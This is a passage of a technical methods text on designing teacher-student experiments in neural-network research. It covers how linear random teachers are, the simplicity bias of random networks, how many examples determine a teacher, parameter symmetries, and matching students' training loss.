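The scale of the teacher's output is easy to overlook. If the output weights have unit variance and the teacher has 100 ReLU units, the output variance is about 34. Dividing the output by the square root of the width, as *Statistical physics of deep learning* does, reduces the variance to 0.34, whatever the width. Dividing by the width reduces it to 0.0034. At that scale, the best linear approximation to the teacher has a mean squared error of about 0.0009, so if a study counted any student with an error below 0.001 as fitting, even a linear model would pass. *Deep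 Learning for Random Objects in Metric Spaces* standardises the teacher's output to roughly zero mean and unit variance, so a given noise level or tolerance has the same meaning for every teacher.

*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) suggests that targets with continuous random output weights are easier to learn than those whose output weights take only a few values.

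The number of teachers determines how precise an average over them can be. If a study trains $S$ students on each of $T$ teachers, the variance of its overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{TS},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between teachers and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance between students of one teacher. Suppose both equal 1 and the budget is 100 runs. Ten teachers with ten students each give a standard error of 0.33, while 50 teachers with two students each give 0.17. But two students are far too few to estimate the distribution of solutions on one training set. A study that needs both can train many students on a few teachers and a couple of students on many others. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* uses five seeds, each with a new teacher, new data and a new student initialisation. That gives five independent problems, but no way of separating variation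 between teachers from variation between students.

### How much of a random teacher is linear

Consider a teacher with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, input weight vectors of length one and independent output weights with mean zero. The inputs are isotropic Gaussians with unit variance, so the input to each unit, $z=w_k\cdot x$, is a standard Gaussian. The unit's output $g(z)=\max(z,0)$ has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $1/2$, and therefore

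$$\mathrm{Var}\,g(z)=\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.341.$$

The best straight-line approximation to $g(z)$ is $z/2$ plus a constant, because the average of $z\,g(z)$ is $1/2$. The variance of $z/2$ is 0.25.

The variance of the whole teacher also contains products of different units' outputs. Each product carries a factor $v_jv_k$, which averages to zero over teachers, so only the units' separate contributions remain. The same is true of the linear part. On average, then, the linear share of the variance is

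$$\frac{1/4}{1/2-1/(2\pi)}\approx\frac{0.250}{0.341}\approx0.73.$$

About 73 per cent of this teacher's variance comes from a linear function of the inputs. In the full ReLU expansion, which *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) uses in a proof, the quadratic term contributes $1/(4\pi)\approx0.080$, or 23 per cent of the variance, and all higher terms together contribute about 3 per cent.

Individual teachers deviate from the average, especially when there are few inputs. In wide teachers with $d$ inputs, the variance of the linear part differs from teacher to teacher, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean. With ten inputs that is 45 per cent, so one draw can easily be 60 per cent linear and the next 80 per cent. An experimenter can compute the linear share of each teacher and check whether it explains differences between them. The experimenter can also reject teachers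 that are too linear, but this changes the distribution of teachers and should be reported.

Other designs have other shares:

| Teacher | Average linear share of variance |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases | 73% |
| The same, with standard Gaussian biases | 85% |
| No biases, equal output weights, as many units as inputs | 59% |
| Two hidden layers of centred ReLU units | 54% |
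| Three hidden layers of centred ReLU units | 39% |
| One hidden layer of $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ units, weight vectors of length 1 | 95% |
| The same, weight vectors of length 5 | 74% |
| The same, extremely long weight vectors | 64% |

The figure for biases uses a formula from *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021), in which the linear coefficient of a unit with bias $b$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $b$. A unit with a bias of 1 is on for most inputs and is 94 per cent linear, compared with 37 per cent for a unit with a bias of −1. The outputs of units with positive biases also vary more, so these units dominate the average.

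Zhou and colleagues use equal output weights, which lower the linear share because the quadratic parts of different units no longer cancel on average. With as many units as inputs, the quadratic share rises to 38 per cent. The figures for deeper teachers follow from a recursion by Cui and colleagues for wide layers. For ReLU units shifted to have zero mean, with each layer's input scaled to unit variance, each layer multiplies the linear share by 0.73.

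Saad and Solla used S-shaped units. With weight vectors of length one, these units give a teacher that is almost entirely linear. Lengthening the vectors makes the teacher less linear, but only up to a point, because the units turn into step functions and a step function is still 64 per cent linear.

Any study with random teachers should therefore report a linear baseline, most simply ridge regression on the same training examples, and express all errors as fractions of the teacher's variance. For the bias-free ReLU teacher, a student with an error of 0.27 may have learned nothing beyond a linear function, and a student with an error of 0.04 nothing beyond a quadratic one, so a quadratic baseline is worth adding too. The same caution applies during training. Students learn the linear and quadratic parts first, and these make up 97 per cent of the variance, so a student that looks simple at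 this stage is fitting a target that is itself mostly simple.

Cui and colleagues also explain why no learner beats ridge regression when the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension. The non-linear part of the teacher then acts just like random noise added to a linear target, although the targets contain no noise. When the number of examples is comparable to the square of the input dimension, a student network can do much better than ridge or kernel regression. In simulations with 30 inputs and a 20-unit ReLU teacher, a 30-unit student reached errors of about $10^{-5}$. Kernel regression, which learns at best a quadratic approximation here, had errors roughly a thousand times larger, and ridge regression did even worse.

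The experimenter can also subtract the linear part from the targets. For the bias-free ReLU teacher, this part is $\tfrac12\sum_k v_k\,w_k\cdot x$, which can be computed from the teacher's weights. The new target remains realisable if the student has two more hidden units than the teacher, because $\max(z,0)-\max(-z,0)=z$ lets a pair of ReLU units represent any linear function. About 88 per cent of the remaining variance is quadratic, so a quadratic fit becomes the essential baseline.

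### The simplicity bias of random networks

A large linear share is one sign of a broader pattern. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function the network computes can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, of which there are $2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}$. The network can represent nearly all of these functions. When the researchers trained it on each of 1,000 randomly chosen strings, it fitted every one.

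They then drew the weights at random $10^8$ times. If all functions were equally likely, the same function would almost certainly never have appeared twice. Some appeared very often, and these were simple ones. The measure of complexity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that a standard compression method can shorten a great deal by reusing repeated patterns. The probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ stayed below a bound of the form

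$$P(f)\le2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Their fit gave $a\approx0.38$ and $b\approx0$, so the bound halves with every 2.6 additional units of complexity.

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proved a related result for wide random ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. For any given string, the nearest string in the other class differs in at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ bits on average. If bits are flipped in random order, the number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to $n$, and was about $n/3$ in simulations. For strings of 1,000 bits, changing the class therefore takes at least 5 well-chosen flips on average, or about 330 random ones. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible classifiers, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

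This result also shows which simple functions random networks favour. Parity has a very short description, but flipping any one bit changes its value, so a wide random ReLU network almost never computes it. Random teachers therefore underrepresent simple rules that are sensitive to small changes in the input.

Only some networks have this preference. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and measured how rapidly its output varied, using Fourier frequencies, polynomial order and compressibility. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, greater depth and larger weights each raised complexity sharply. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low.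 Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to zero mean and unit variance, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, while width had no effect on it.

A random transformer is no more neutral as a teacher than a random ReLU network, because the complexity of its output also depends on the activation function. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2, each with its own random weights. The sequences were fairly simple with the model's default activation, simpler with ReLU, and more complex with tanh or sine.

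However, whether a teacher is simple depends on the measure. Teney and colleagues' frequency measures barely change with depth in ReLU networks, but the linear share of a centred ReLU teacher falls from 73 to 39 per cent between one and three hidden layers. A study that describes its teachers as simple should name the measure and report its value for the teachers it drew.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used weight size to change a network's bias without changing its architecture. They took tanh networks with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and raised the spread of the weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. This moves the networks from an ordered regime, in which nearby inputs stay close from layer to layer, to a chaotic one, in which small differences grow. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit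 of complexity. At $\sigma_w=1$, the preference for simple functions almost cancelled this growth, so random draws covered the range of complexities fairly evenly. At $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most draws were complex because there are so many more complex functions. ReLU networks barely changed over the same range.

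The recursion of Cui and colleagues shows how large this effect can be in a regression teacher. With ten wide layers of $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ units and weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the size of the preceding layer, the linear share is 94 per cent at $\sigma_w=1$ and 3 per cent at $\sigma_w=8$. Two studies could therefore both describe their teachers as ten-layer networks with random Gaussian weights, even if one used a nearly linear target and the other an almost entirely nonlinear one.

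Mingard and colleagues also trained networks from both starting distributions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks that started at $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

A target with no structure would be a uniformly random function, whose values on half the inputs carry no information about its values on the other half. Teney and colleagues came close to this with a network that gives every Fourier frequency the same weight. Its random functions look like white noise, and they found the network "practically useless" as a learner. Any random teacher that students can learn from a sample has some structure, and the experimenter's choices determine what kind.

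### The circularity objection

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that architecture and initialisation define a prior over functions before training begins. A random teacher with the student's architecture and initialisation is a draw from that prior. If an experiment finds that the student learns such teachers well, the result partly reflects the prior they share.

The same student can have very different chances of picking the teacher's function, depending on how the teacher is chosen. Suppose that four functions fit the training data, and that the student's prior, conditioned on the data, gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the teacher is drawn from this same distribution, a student that samples from it picks the teacher's function with probability $0.7^2+3\times0.1^2=0.52$. The probability falls to 0.25 if all four functions are equally likely to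 be the teacher, and to 0.16 if the teacher's distribution instead gives 0.7 to one of the student's less likely functions and 0.1 to each of the rest.

The choice of teacher especially affects guess-and-check. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains that simple functions take up a relatively large part of the prior, so a few random draws may be enough to fit a simple target. A random teacher tends to be simple, so success with random teachers may be weak evidence that guess-and-check works on harder targets.

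The objection is strongest against comparisons between architectures, because the teacher usually shares its architecture with only one of the learners. It is weaker when the learners differ only in their optimiser, although an optimiser that samples the prior faithfully still has an advantage. The objection also does not explain a systematic departure from the prior. If trained students are consistently smoother than posterior samples, the teacher cannot be the reason, because both fit the same data.

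Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, offers a practical test of how far a comparison of learners depends on the process that generated the data. The learners predicted choices in a bandit task, in which a participant repeatedly picks one of four options and receives a reward. They included two neural networks, a GRU (a recurrent network) and a transformer, and a simple rule called RW, which moves the value of the chosen option towards each reward. Xie then replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's and checked whether a learner's predictions changed in the same way as the predictions of the process that generated the choices.

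The original generator was a hand-written rule that updates values in the same way as RW. When rewards alone drove its preferences, RW predicted choices less accurately than either network but had the smallest response error, at 0.407, against 0.501 for the GRU and 0.592 for the transformer. Xie acknowledges that the shared update rule may partly explain this. As a control, Xie generated new choices from networks with entirely random weights and trained new learners on them:

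| Generator | Size of its own response (nats) | RW error | GRU error | Transformer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.067 | 0.407 | 0.501 | 0.592 |
| Random GRU | 0.00083 | 0.01530 | 0.01519 | 0.01510 |
| Random transformer | 0.00398 | 0.03699 | 0.03694 | 0.03465 |

The second column shows how much the generator's log-probability of the recorded choices drops when the rewards are replaced. RW goes from first place to last when a random network replaces the hand-written rule. Xie concludes that replacing the random GRU with a random transformer "changes the comparison's scale and ordering". The errors in the table more than double, which supports the change in scale, but the learners rank in the same order under both random generators.

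The margins are also tiny. The random GRU hardly responded to rewards, and its choices were almost as unpredictable as uniform guessing, so there was little for any learner to reproduce. Xie used only three random networks of each kind and treats these controls as exploratory. The transformer had a slightly lower error than the GRU even on choices from a random GRU, so the controls do not show that learners do best on generators of their own architecture. A random generator can remove one kind of favouritism along with most of the signal. Before training students, an experimenter should check that the teacher's output depends appreciably on whatever the study is about.

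### Remedies

One remedy is to vary the teacher's weight variance while keeping the student's initialisation fixed. This requires an activation such as tanh, because changing the weight variance of a bias-free ReLU teacher only rescales its output. If a student's advantage disappears as the teachers become more complex, the advantage depended on a match between student and teacher. It also helps to record whether the student learns functions simpler or more complex than the target, because a shift in either direction reveals a preference even when it increases the student's error. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the function that networks initialised at $\sigma_w=1$ learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while networks initialised at $\sigma_w=8$ typically learned functions more complex than the target.

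Training each kind of student on each kind of teacher separates an architecture's general advantage from the advantage of matching the teacher. Suppose that, as a fraction of the teacher's variance, ReLU students have an error of 0.10 on ReLU teachers and 0.20 on tanh teachers, while tanh students have errors of 0.18 and 0.12 on the same teachers. Both kinds of student average 0.15, so neither architecture is better overall, but on each kind of teacher the matching student's error is 0.08 lower. A researcher who used only ReLU teachers would attribute the whole 0.08 to a general advantage of ReLU students.

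When the teacher and student have different architectures, the student may no longer be able to represent the target exactly. For example, a finite ReLU network cannot reproduce a tanh teacher exactly on every input, although it can still fit a finite training set. The student also needs enough units to approximate the teacher closely, or the comparison will measure capacity rather than inductive bias. The exact benchmarks for matched pairs no longer apply. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* leaves teachers with a mismatched architecture to future work.

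Structured teachers can include functions that random networks almost never compute. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plain feedforward networks on noisy parity, where the label depends on $k$ of the input bits. A linear function explains none of the variance of parity on two or more uniformly random bits, but 73 per cent of the variance of the bias-free ReLU teacher. Teney and colleagues used sums of whole numbers modulo 10, 7 or 4, where a smaller modulus makes the target vary more rapidly. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three moduli but generalised only for modulo 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three after the experimenters tuned the scale of the signals entering each activation. The ReLU network's weakness would have been hard to see with random ReLU teachers alone.

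Results for random and structured teachers should be reported side by side, because an average over both would depend on how many of each the experimenter included.

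## Choosing the inputs and the number of examples

A learner can show a preference between functions only when more than one fits the training data. A training set is underdetermined if its interpolating solutions give different outputs on new inputs, and determined if all of them, or all but a negligible share, compute the teacher's function. Which case applies depends mainly on the number of examples, but also on the input distribution and any noise in the targets.

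### Linear regression

A linear student $f(x;w)=w\cdot x$ with $d$ weights fits $n$ noise-free examples from a teacher $w^*$ exactly when $w-w^*$ is orthogonal to every training input $x_\mu$. If the inputs are in general position and $n<d$, the differences $w-w^*$ that satisfy this condition form a subspace of dimension $d-n$, so many students fit the data. Once $n\geq d$, the student must equal the teacher.

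As in the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent never changes the part of $w$ at right angles to the training inputs. For isotropic inputs, that part contains on average a fraction $1-n/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. If the inputs have unit variance, a student that starts at $w_0$ ends with an expected error of

$$\Bigl(1-\frac nd\Bigr)\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2 .$$

With 20 dimensions and a teacher of squared length 1, a student that starts at zero has an expected error of 0.75 after training on 5 examples, 0.25 after 15 and zero after 20. A student that starts at an independent random vector of squared length 1 has twice that error, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25 and then to zero. An experimenter who used 30 examples would find that the starting weights have no effect, but only because that many examples fully determine the trained student's weights.

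### Weights that compute the same function

In a network with hidden units, different weights can compute the same function, so counting weights overstates how much the data have to determine. Take the ReLU network

$$f(x)=3\max(x_1+2x_2,0)-\max(x_2-x_1,0).$$

Swapping the two units only reorders the sum. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight gives $1.5\max(2x_1+4x_2,0)$, which is the same function. At the input (1, 1), both versions of the network output 9.

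Swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged for any activation. Continuous rescaling works only if multiplying the activation's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, so it fails for tanh. A tanh unit has a sign symmetry instead, because flipping the signs of all its incoming weights and its output weight leaves the function unchanged. For a tanh network with five hidden units, swaps and sign flips give $5!\times2^5=3{,}840$ separate parameter settings that compute the same function, whereas the equivalent settings of a ReLU network form continuous families. Deeper networks inherit the symmetries of their parts, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) tabulates by component.

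Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that arbitrarily close to any setting of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network's weights there are settings with no symmetries except swaps and rescalings. The exceptions come from the identity $\max(z,0)-\max(-z,0)=z$. For example, these two networks agree on every input:

$$\max(x_1+x_2-2,0)+\max(-x_1-1,0)+\max(-x_2-1,0)-6,$$
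$$\max(2-x_1-x_2,0)+\max(x_1+1,0)+\max(x_2+1,0)-10.$$

Each unit in one network is on exactly where its counterpart in the other is off. The example works only because the three incoming weight vectors add up to zero. This has probability zero in a teacher with continuous random weights, but it can occur in a student with surplus units.

Surplus units also enlarge the teacher-equivalent set in simpler ways. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists several. A student can duplicate a unit and split its output weight between the copies, or add a group of units whose outputs cancel. It can also give a unit an output weight of zero, which leaves all $d$ of that unit's incoming weights free.

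### How many examples determine the teacher

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, used the size of the teacher-equivalent set to bound the number of examples that determine the teacher. Let $p$ be the number of student weights and $q$ the dimension of the teacher-equivalent set, meaning the number of directions in which a student can move while still computing the teacher's function. If

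$$n\ge p-q+1,$$

then a student drawn at random from the interpolating solutions has exactly zero error on new inputs, with probability one. The draw can follow any distribution that has a density relative to the uniform one.

The theorem requires a realisable target, noise-free examples and weights from a bounded region. The inputs must come from a distribution with a density, which rules out Boolean inputs. The student's output must also be an analytic function of both weights and inputs, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units satisfy this condition, but ReLU networks do not.

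The proof works by counting dimensions. If a weight setting fits all the examples so far but computes the wrong function, the difference between its function and the teacher's is analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The next random example therefore almost surely eliminates that setting. By the same argument, each example lowers the dimension of the set of wrong solutions by at least one, to at most $p-n$ after $n$ examples. The teacher-equivalent set keeps its dimension $q$ because its members fit every example. Once $p-n$ is less than $q$, the wrong solutions have no volume within the set of interpolating solutions, just as a curve has no area within a surface.

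For example, suppose a tanh teacher has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and no biases, and the student has the same form but 20 hidden units. The student has $20\times11=220$ weights. Giving its 15 surplus units zero output weight leaves their 150 incoming weights free, so $q$ is at least 150 and 71 examples are enough. In general, for $d$ inputs, $M$ teacher units and $K$ student units, this count gives a threshold of $Md+K+1$. Doubling the student's width to 40 adds 220 weights but raises the threshold only from 71 to 91. For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues found a bound of one more than the number of weights in the teacher, regardless of the student's size.

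These thresholds are upper bounds. In linear regression the formula gives $d+1$ examples, although $d$ are enough. The formula can also be very accurate. With the activation $g(z)=z^2$ and equal output weights, rotating the hidden units' weight vectors among themselves leaves the function unchanged, and $M$ units have $M(M-1)/2$ independent rotations. For 100 inputs and 50 units in both networks, the threshold is $5{,}000-1{,}225+1=3{,}776$ examples, close to the 3,750 ($0.375\,d^2$) calculated by Maillard and colleagues.

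An example shows why the theorem fails for ReLU networks with biases. Let the teacher be $\max(x,0)$ and let all training inputs lie between −2 and 2. The student $\max(x,0)+5\max(x-2,0)$ fits every example but outputs 8 at $x=3$, where the teacher outputs 3. The student still fits after any small change to the extra unit that keeps its output at zero throughout the training range, so such solutions are not rare. With more examples, these students must match the teacher over a wider range, but no finite number of examples rules them out if the inputs are Gaussian.

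Yoshida and colleagues tested their bound with guess-and-check, collecting 1,000 deep linear students at each number of examples. The test losses were consistent with the bound but did not reach zero, because the students only had to bring the training loss below 0.01. They also trained 2,000 convolutional networks on subsets of the MNIST digit images and found the results consistent with an estimated threshold. This second test is weaker because MNIST has no teacher network. They instead estimated the dimension of the "teacher-equivalent" set from 30,000 networks trained on the full dataset, which are not guaranteed to compute the same function.

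### Training is not a random draw

The theorem does not cover which solutions a particular optimiser finds. In *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target*, Zhao, Bai and Zhang (2024) ran a small sweep that shows the difference. Their student had one input and two tanh units, with six weights in all, including biases. The teacher was a single unit, $\tanh(x+1)$. They drew the inputs from a standard Gaussian, with five random draws, and started gradient descent from weights of about $10^{-20}$. They counted any error below $10^{-8}$ as recovery of the teacher.

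| Examples | When gradient descent recovered the teacher |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never |
| 3 | Only from exceptional starts, with the two units matched or one of them inactive |
| 4 | From some starts with some draws of the inputs, and from none with others |
| 5 | From every start with some draws, but not with others |
| 6 | Always |

The teacher-equivalent set has dimension two here, because a surplus unit with zero output weight can have any incoming weight and any bias. The theorem's threshold is therefore five examples, but gradient descent could still reach a wrong solution with that many. With five examples, the wrong solutions form at most curves, while the correct ones include a surface. A random draw from the solutions would miss the curves, but gradient descent starts outside the set of solutions, and a region of starting weights can lead to the same curve.

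A formula also gives the lower end of the sweep. *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (2023) defines the optimistic sample size as the fewest examples that allow a student to recover the teacher from the best possible starting point. *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (2024) shows that, for one hidden layer of tanh units without biases, this size is $M(d+1)$, whatever the student's width. A bias acts as the weight of an extra input that is always 1, so the teacher in the small sweep has $d=2$ and an optimistic sample size of three.

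The teacher with 10 inputs and 5 units has an optimistic sample size of 55. With a 20-unit student, almost all interpolating solutions are correct once there are at least 71 examples. No wrong ones remain at 221 examples, one more than the number of student weights, because the dimension count then falls below zero. Between 71 and 220 examples, two optimisers could differ in how often they reach the exceptional wrong solutions. With 221 or more, any difference between the functions they learn must come from an imperfect fit.

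### Which equivalent weights training reaches

Even when the data determine the function, many different weights can compute it, and training affects which of them the student reaches. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies this for networks that average the squares of their hidden units' inputs. The students used each Gaussian example for a single gradient step, and the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular and equally long. With $K$ student units and $M$ teacher units, the zero-error solutions form a set of dimension $KM-M(M+1)/2$. The dimension is 12 for six student units and three teacher units, and still 3 when both networks have three units.

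For small learning rates, Bocchi and colleagues showed that the student converges to the zero-error solution nearest its starting weights. Let $R$ be the table of overlaps between student and teacher units, with one row for each student unit. The combination

$$R\,(R^{\mathsf T}R)^{-1/2}$$

stays constant during training, so the starting overlaps fix the final weights. If a single teacher unit has overlaps of 0.03 and 0.04 with two student units, this combination is (0.6, 0.8). The student units end as $0.6\sqrt2$ and $0.8\sqrt2$ times the teacher's weight vector, and the average of their squared outputs equals the teacher's output.

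In simulations with six student units, three teacher units and 10,000 inputs, the average of ten runs closely followed the equations for the overlaps. Solving those equations from one set of starting overlaps led to the predicted solution. Other random starts also reached zero error, but at solutions some distance from the predicted one.

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, trained ReLU students without biases on a linear teacher. Unlike Bocchi and colleagues, they sampled repeatedly from one fixed dataset of Gaussian inputs. Two hidden units must point along the teacher's direction and its opposite to fit exactly. With four or more units, there are infinitely many other exact solutions. For the teacher $y=x_1$, one of them is

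$$\tfrac12\bigl[\max(x_1+x_2,0)-\max(-x_1-x_2,0)+\max(x_1-x_2,0)-\max(x_2-x_1,0)\bigr],$$

in which every unit points 45 degrees away from the teacher's line. The gradient is zero at such a solution, so a student that started there would never move.

If the starting weights are small enough, however, stochastic gradient descent turns every unit towards the teacher's direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of the unit's output weight. While the student's output is tiny, its error is almost exactly the negative of the teacher's output. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, this error pulls each unit towards one of those two directions, regardless of the unit's current direction. Let $A$ be the size of a unit's output weight and $B$ the component of its incoming weights in the direction of the pull. Each makes the other grow, so $A+B$ grows exponentially while $A-B$ shrinks.

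The starting value of $A+B$ also predicts how much each unit contributes after training. Among units with the same output sign, each unit's share of the total contribution is proportional to the square of this value. For example, if two such units both start with $A=1$, measured relative to the small starting scale, and have $B=0.5$ and $B=-0.5$, their sums are 1.5 and 0.5 and their final shares are 90 and 10 per cent. Tsikouras and colleagues tested the prediction with 2,000 examples in 20 dimensions, using students with 4, 16 and 64 units and 20 runs at each width. The logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width, and the median relative error was at most about 9 per cent. The proof covers only linear teachers and small starting weights.

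A similar sum determined the outcome for the two-unit tanh students of Zhao and colleagues, but the outcome changed more abruptly. With six examples and 400 random starts, the two units became copies that shared the output weight if the ratio of their starting sums was between about 0.74 and 1.35 in absolute value. Otherwise, one unit's output weight went to zero and the other unit produced the whole output. In all three studies, students with very different weights can compute the same function. A claim about inductive bias should therefore specify whether the bias is toward certain functions or certain weights.

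### Input distributions

Isotropic Gaussian inputs are the usual choice because they favour no direction and allow exact calculations. Inputs on a sphere are nearly equivalent in high dimensions, because the length of a Gaussian vector then varies little. Its standard deviation is about 7 per cent of its mean in 100 dimensions, compared with 52 per cent in two. For a ReLU teacher without biases, the length carries no extra information because the output scales with the input.

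The radius of the sphere matters more for tanh. On the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, the input to a unit with a weight vector of length one has a standard deviation of 0.1. In that range tanh is almost a straight line, so more than 99.9 per cent of the teacher's variance is linear. A radius of $\sqrt d$ gives the inputs the same scale as Gaussian inputs with unit variance.

Bounded inputs, such as points drawn uniformly from a cube, make it easy to separate interpolation from extrapolation. Two analytic networks that agree throughout the cube also agree outside it, but two ReLU networks may not, so experimenters who use ReLU networks have to state the region in which students count as equivalent to the teacher. Natural images vary mostly along a few directions, and no number of images can determine weights that act only on pixels that never change.

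### Fixed or fresh examples, with or without noise

A fixed training set lets the experimenter control how many functions fit the data and train students until they interpolate it. If students instead see fresh examples at every step, the number of examples grows with training time. A run of 10,000 steps with 100 examples per step uses a million examples, which is usually far into the determined regime. Studies of which interpolating function students reach therefore need a fixed set. Fresh examples suit studies of the order in which students learn parts of the teacher, or of which equivalent weights they reach.

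A student that fits noisy targets exactly also fits the noise. In the 20-dimensional linear example, noise with variance 0.01 raises the expected error of the smallest-norm solution from 0.10 to 0.28 at 18 examples. At 22 examples the error is 0.20, where it would be zero without noise, and by 40 it has fallen to about 0.01. The noise causes the peak near 20 examples, but the peak could easily be mistaken for a change in the student's inductive bias. Noise-free targets are the better default because they avoid this problem.

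Noise also increases the number of examples a student needs to learn the teacher's units. *Statistical physics of deep learning* analyses tanh networks half as wide as their input, with a noise variance of 0.1 and two sizes of output weight, one three times the other. In theory, an optimal student learns only the linear part of the teacher at first, and its error stays flat as the number of examples grows. The error then drops when the units with large output weights become learnable. The units with small output weights become learnable only at about $5d^2$ examples, or ten per weight. An experimenter who tested only the range where the error is flat would wrongly conclude that more data do not help.

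Teachers whose output weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no single threshold in the number of examples. For these teachers, the error law in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* implies that doubling the number of learnable units requires four times as many examples.

### Planning a sweep

The following plan uses the noise-free tanh teacher with 10 inputs and 5 units and the 20-unit student.

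1. Calculate the optimistic sample size $M(d+1)$, the theorem's threshold $Md+K+1$ and the number of student weights plus one. Here they are 55, 71 and 221.
2. Choose numbers of examples on both sides of these values, such as 10, 20, 40, 55, 63, 71, 110 and 250. Put several below 55, where interpolating solutions have the most room to differ.
3. Draw one long list of inputs and use the first $n$ for each training set, so that adding examples can only remove solutions. Keep the teacher, starting weights and test inputs the same throughout.
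4. Repeat the sweep with several lists and several teachers. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the outcome at four and five examples depended on which inputs they had drawn.
5. At each point, train many students with every learner, and measure the function distance between students as well as their distance from the teacher. Students that agree with one another but not with the teacher share a preference that the data did not impose.
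6. Use the run with 250 examples as a control. Every exact fit there computes the teacher's function, so any remaining difference between learners measures how imperfectly they fit. Differences of that size at smaller $n$ are not evidence of a preference.
7. For ReLU students, noisy targets or strongly correlated inputs, treat the formulas as rough guides. Find the transition by increasing $n$ until the distance between students stops falling, and include some test inputs beyond the training range.
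8. Plot the difference between learners against $n$ divided by the threshold, so that teachers of different sizes share one axis, and report the whole curve instead of a single point.

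## Training students until they fit equally well

Students can only show a preference among interpolating solutions if they reach such solutions. If one learner's students finish training with a higher training loss than another's, they compute different functions for that reason alone, and the difference can look like an inductive bias.

### Leftover training loss

A linear teacher has weights (1, 1), and its large training set has inputs whose first component has variance 1 and whose second has variance 0.01. The examples determine both weights, so only one linear function fits them exactly. Two students start from (0, 0), one trained with gradient descent and the other with Adam, and each stops when its training loss reaches 0.001. Gradient descent learns the first weight a hundred times as fast as the second and stops at (1, 0.55). Adam moves both weights by equal amounts and stops at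 (0.96, 0.96). On new isotropic inputs with unit variance, the function distance from the teacher is 0.2 for the first student and 0.004 for the second. An experimenter could easily conclude that gradient descent favours functions that depend less on the second input, but the first student's second weight is below 1 only because training stopped too early.

These two students have the same training loss, so matching the loss at a single level is not enough. A better method is to save each student's weights when its loss first falls below each of several levels, such as $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, and compare the learners at every level. Here each thousandfold drop in the loss also shrinks both function distances a thousandfold, so the difference disappears. A difference does reflect a preference if it levels off above zero as the loss falls, as it does in the earlier two-weight model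 with a single training example. In that model, gradient descent approaches (0.8, 0.4) and Adam approaches (0.667, 0.667), and the function distance between them settles at about 0.09.

### Telling a finished run from a stuck one

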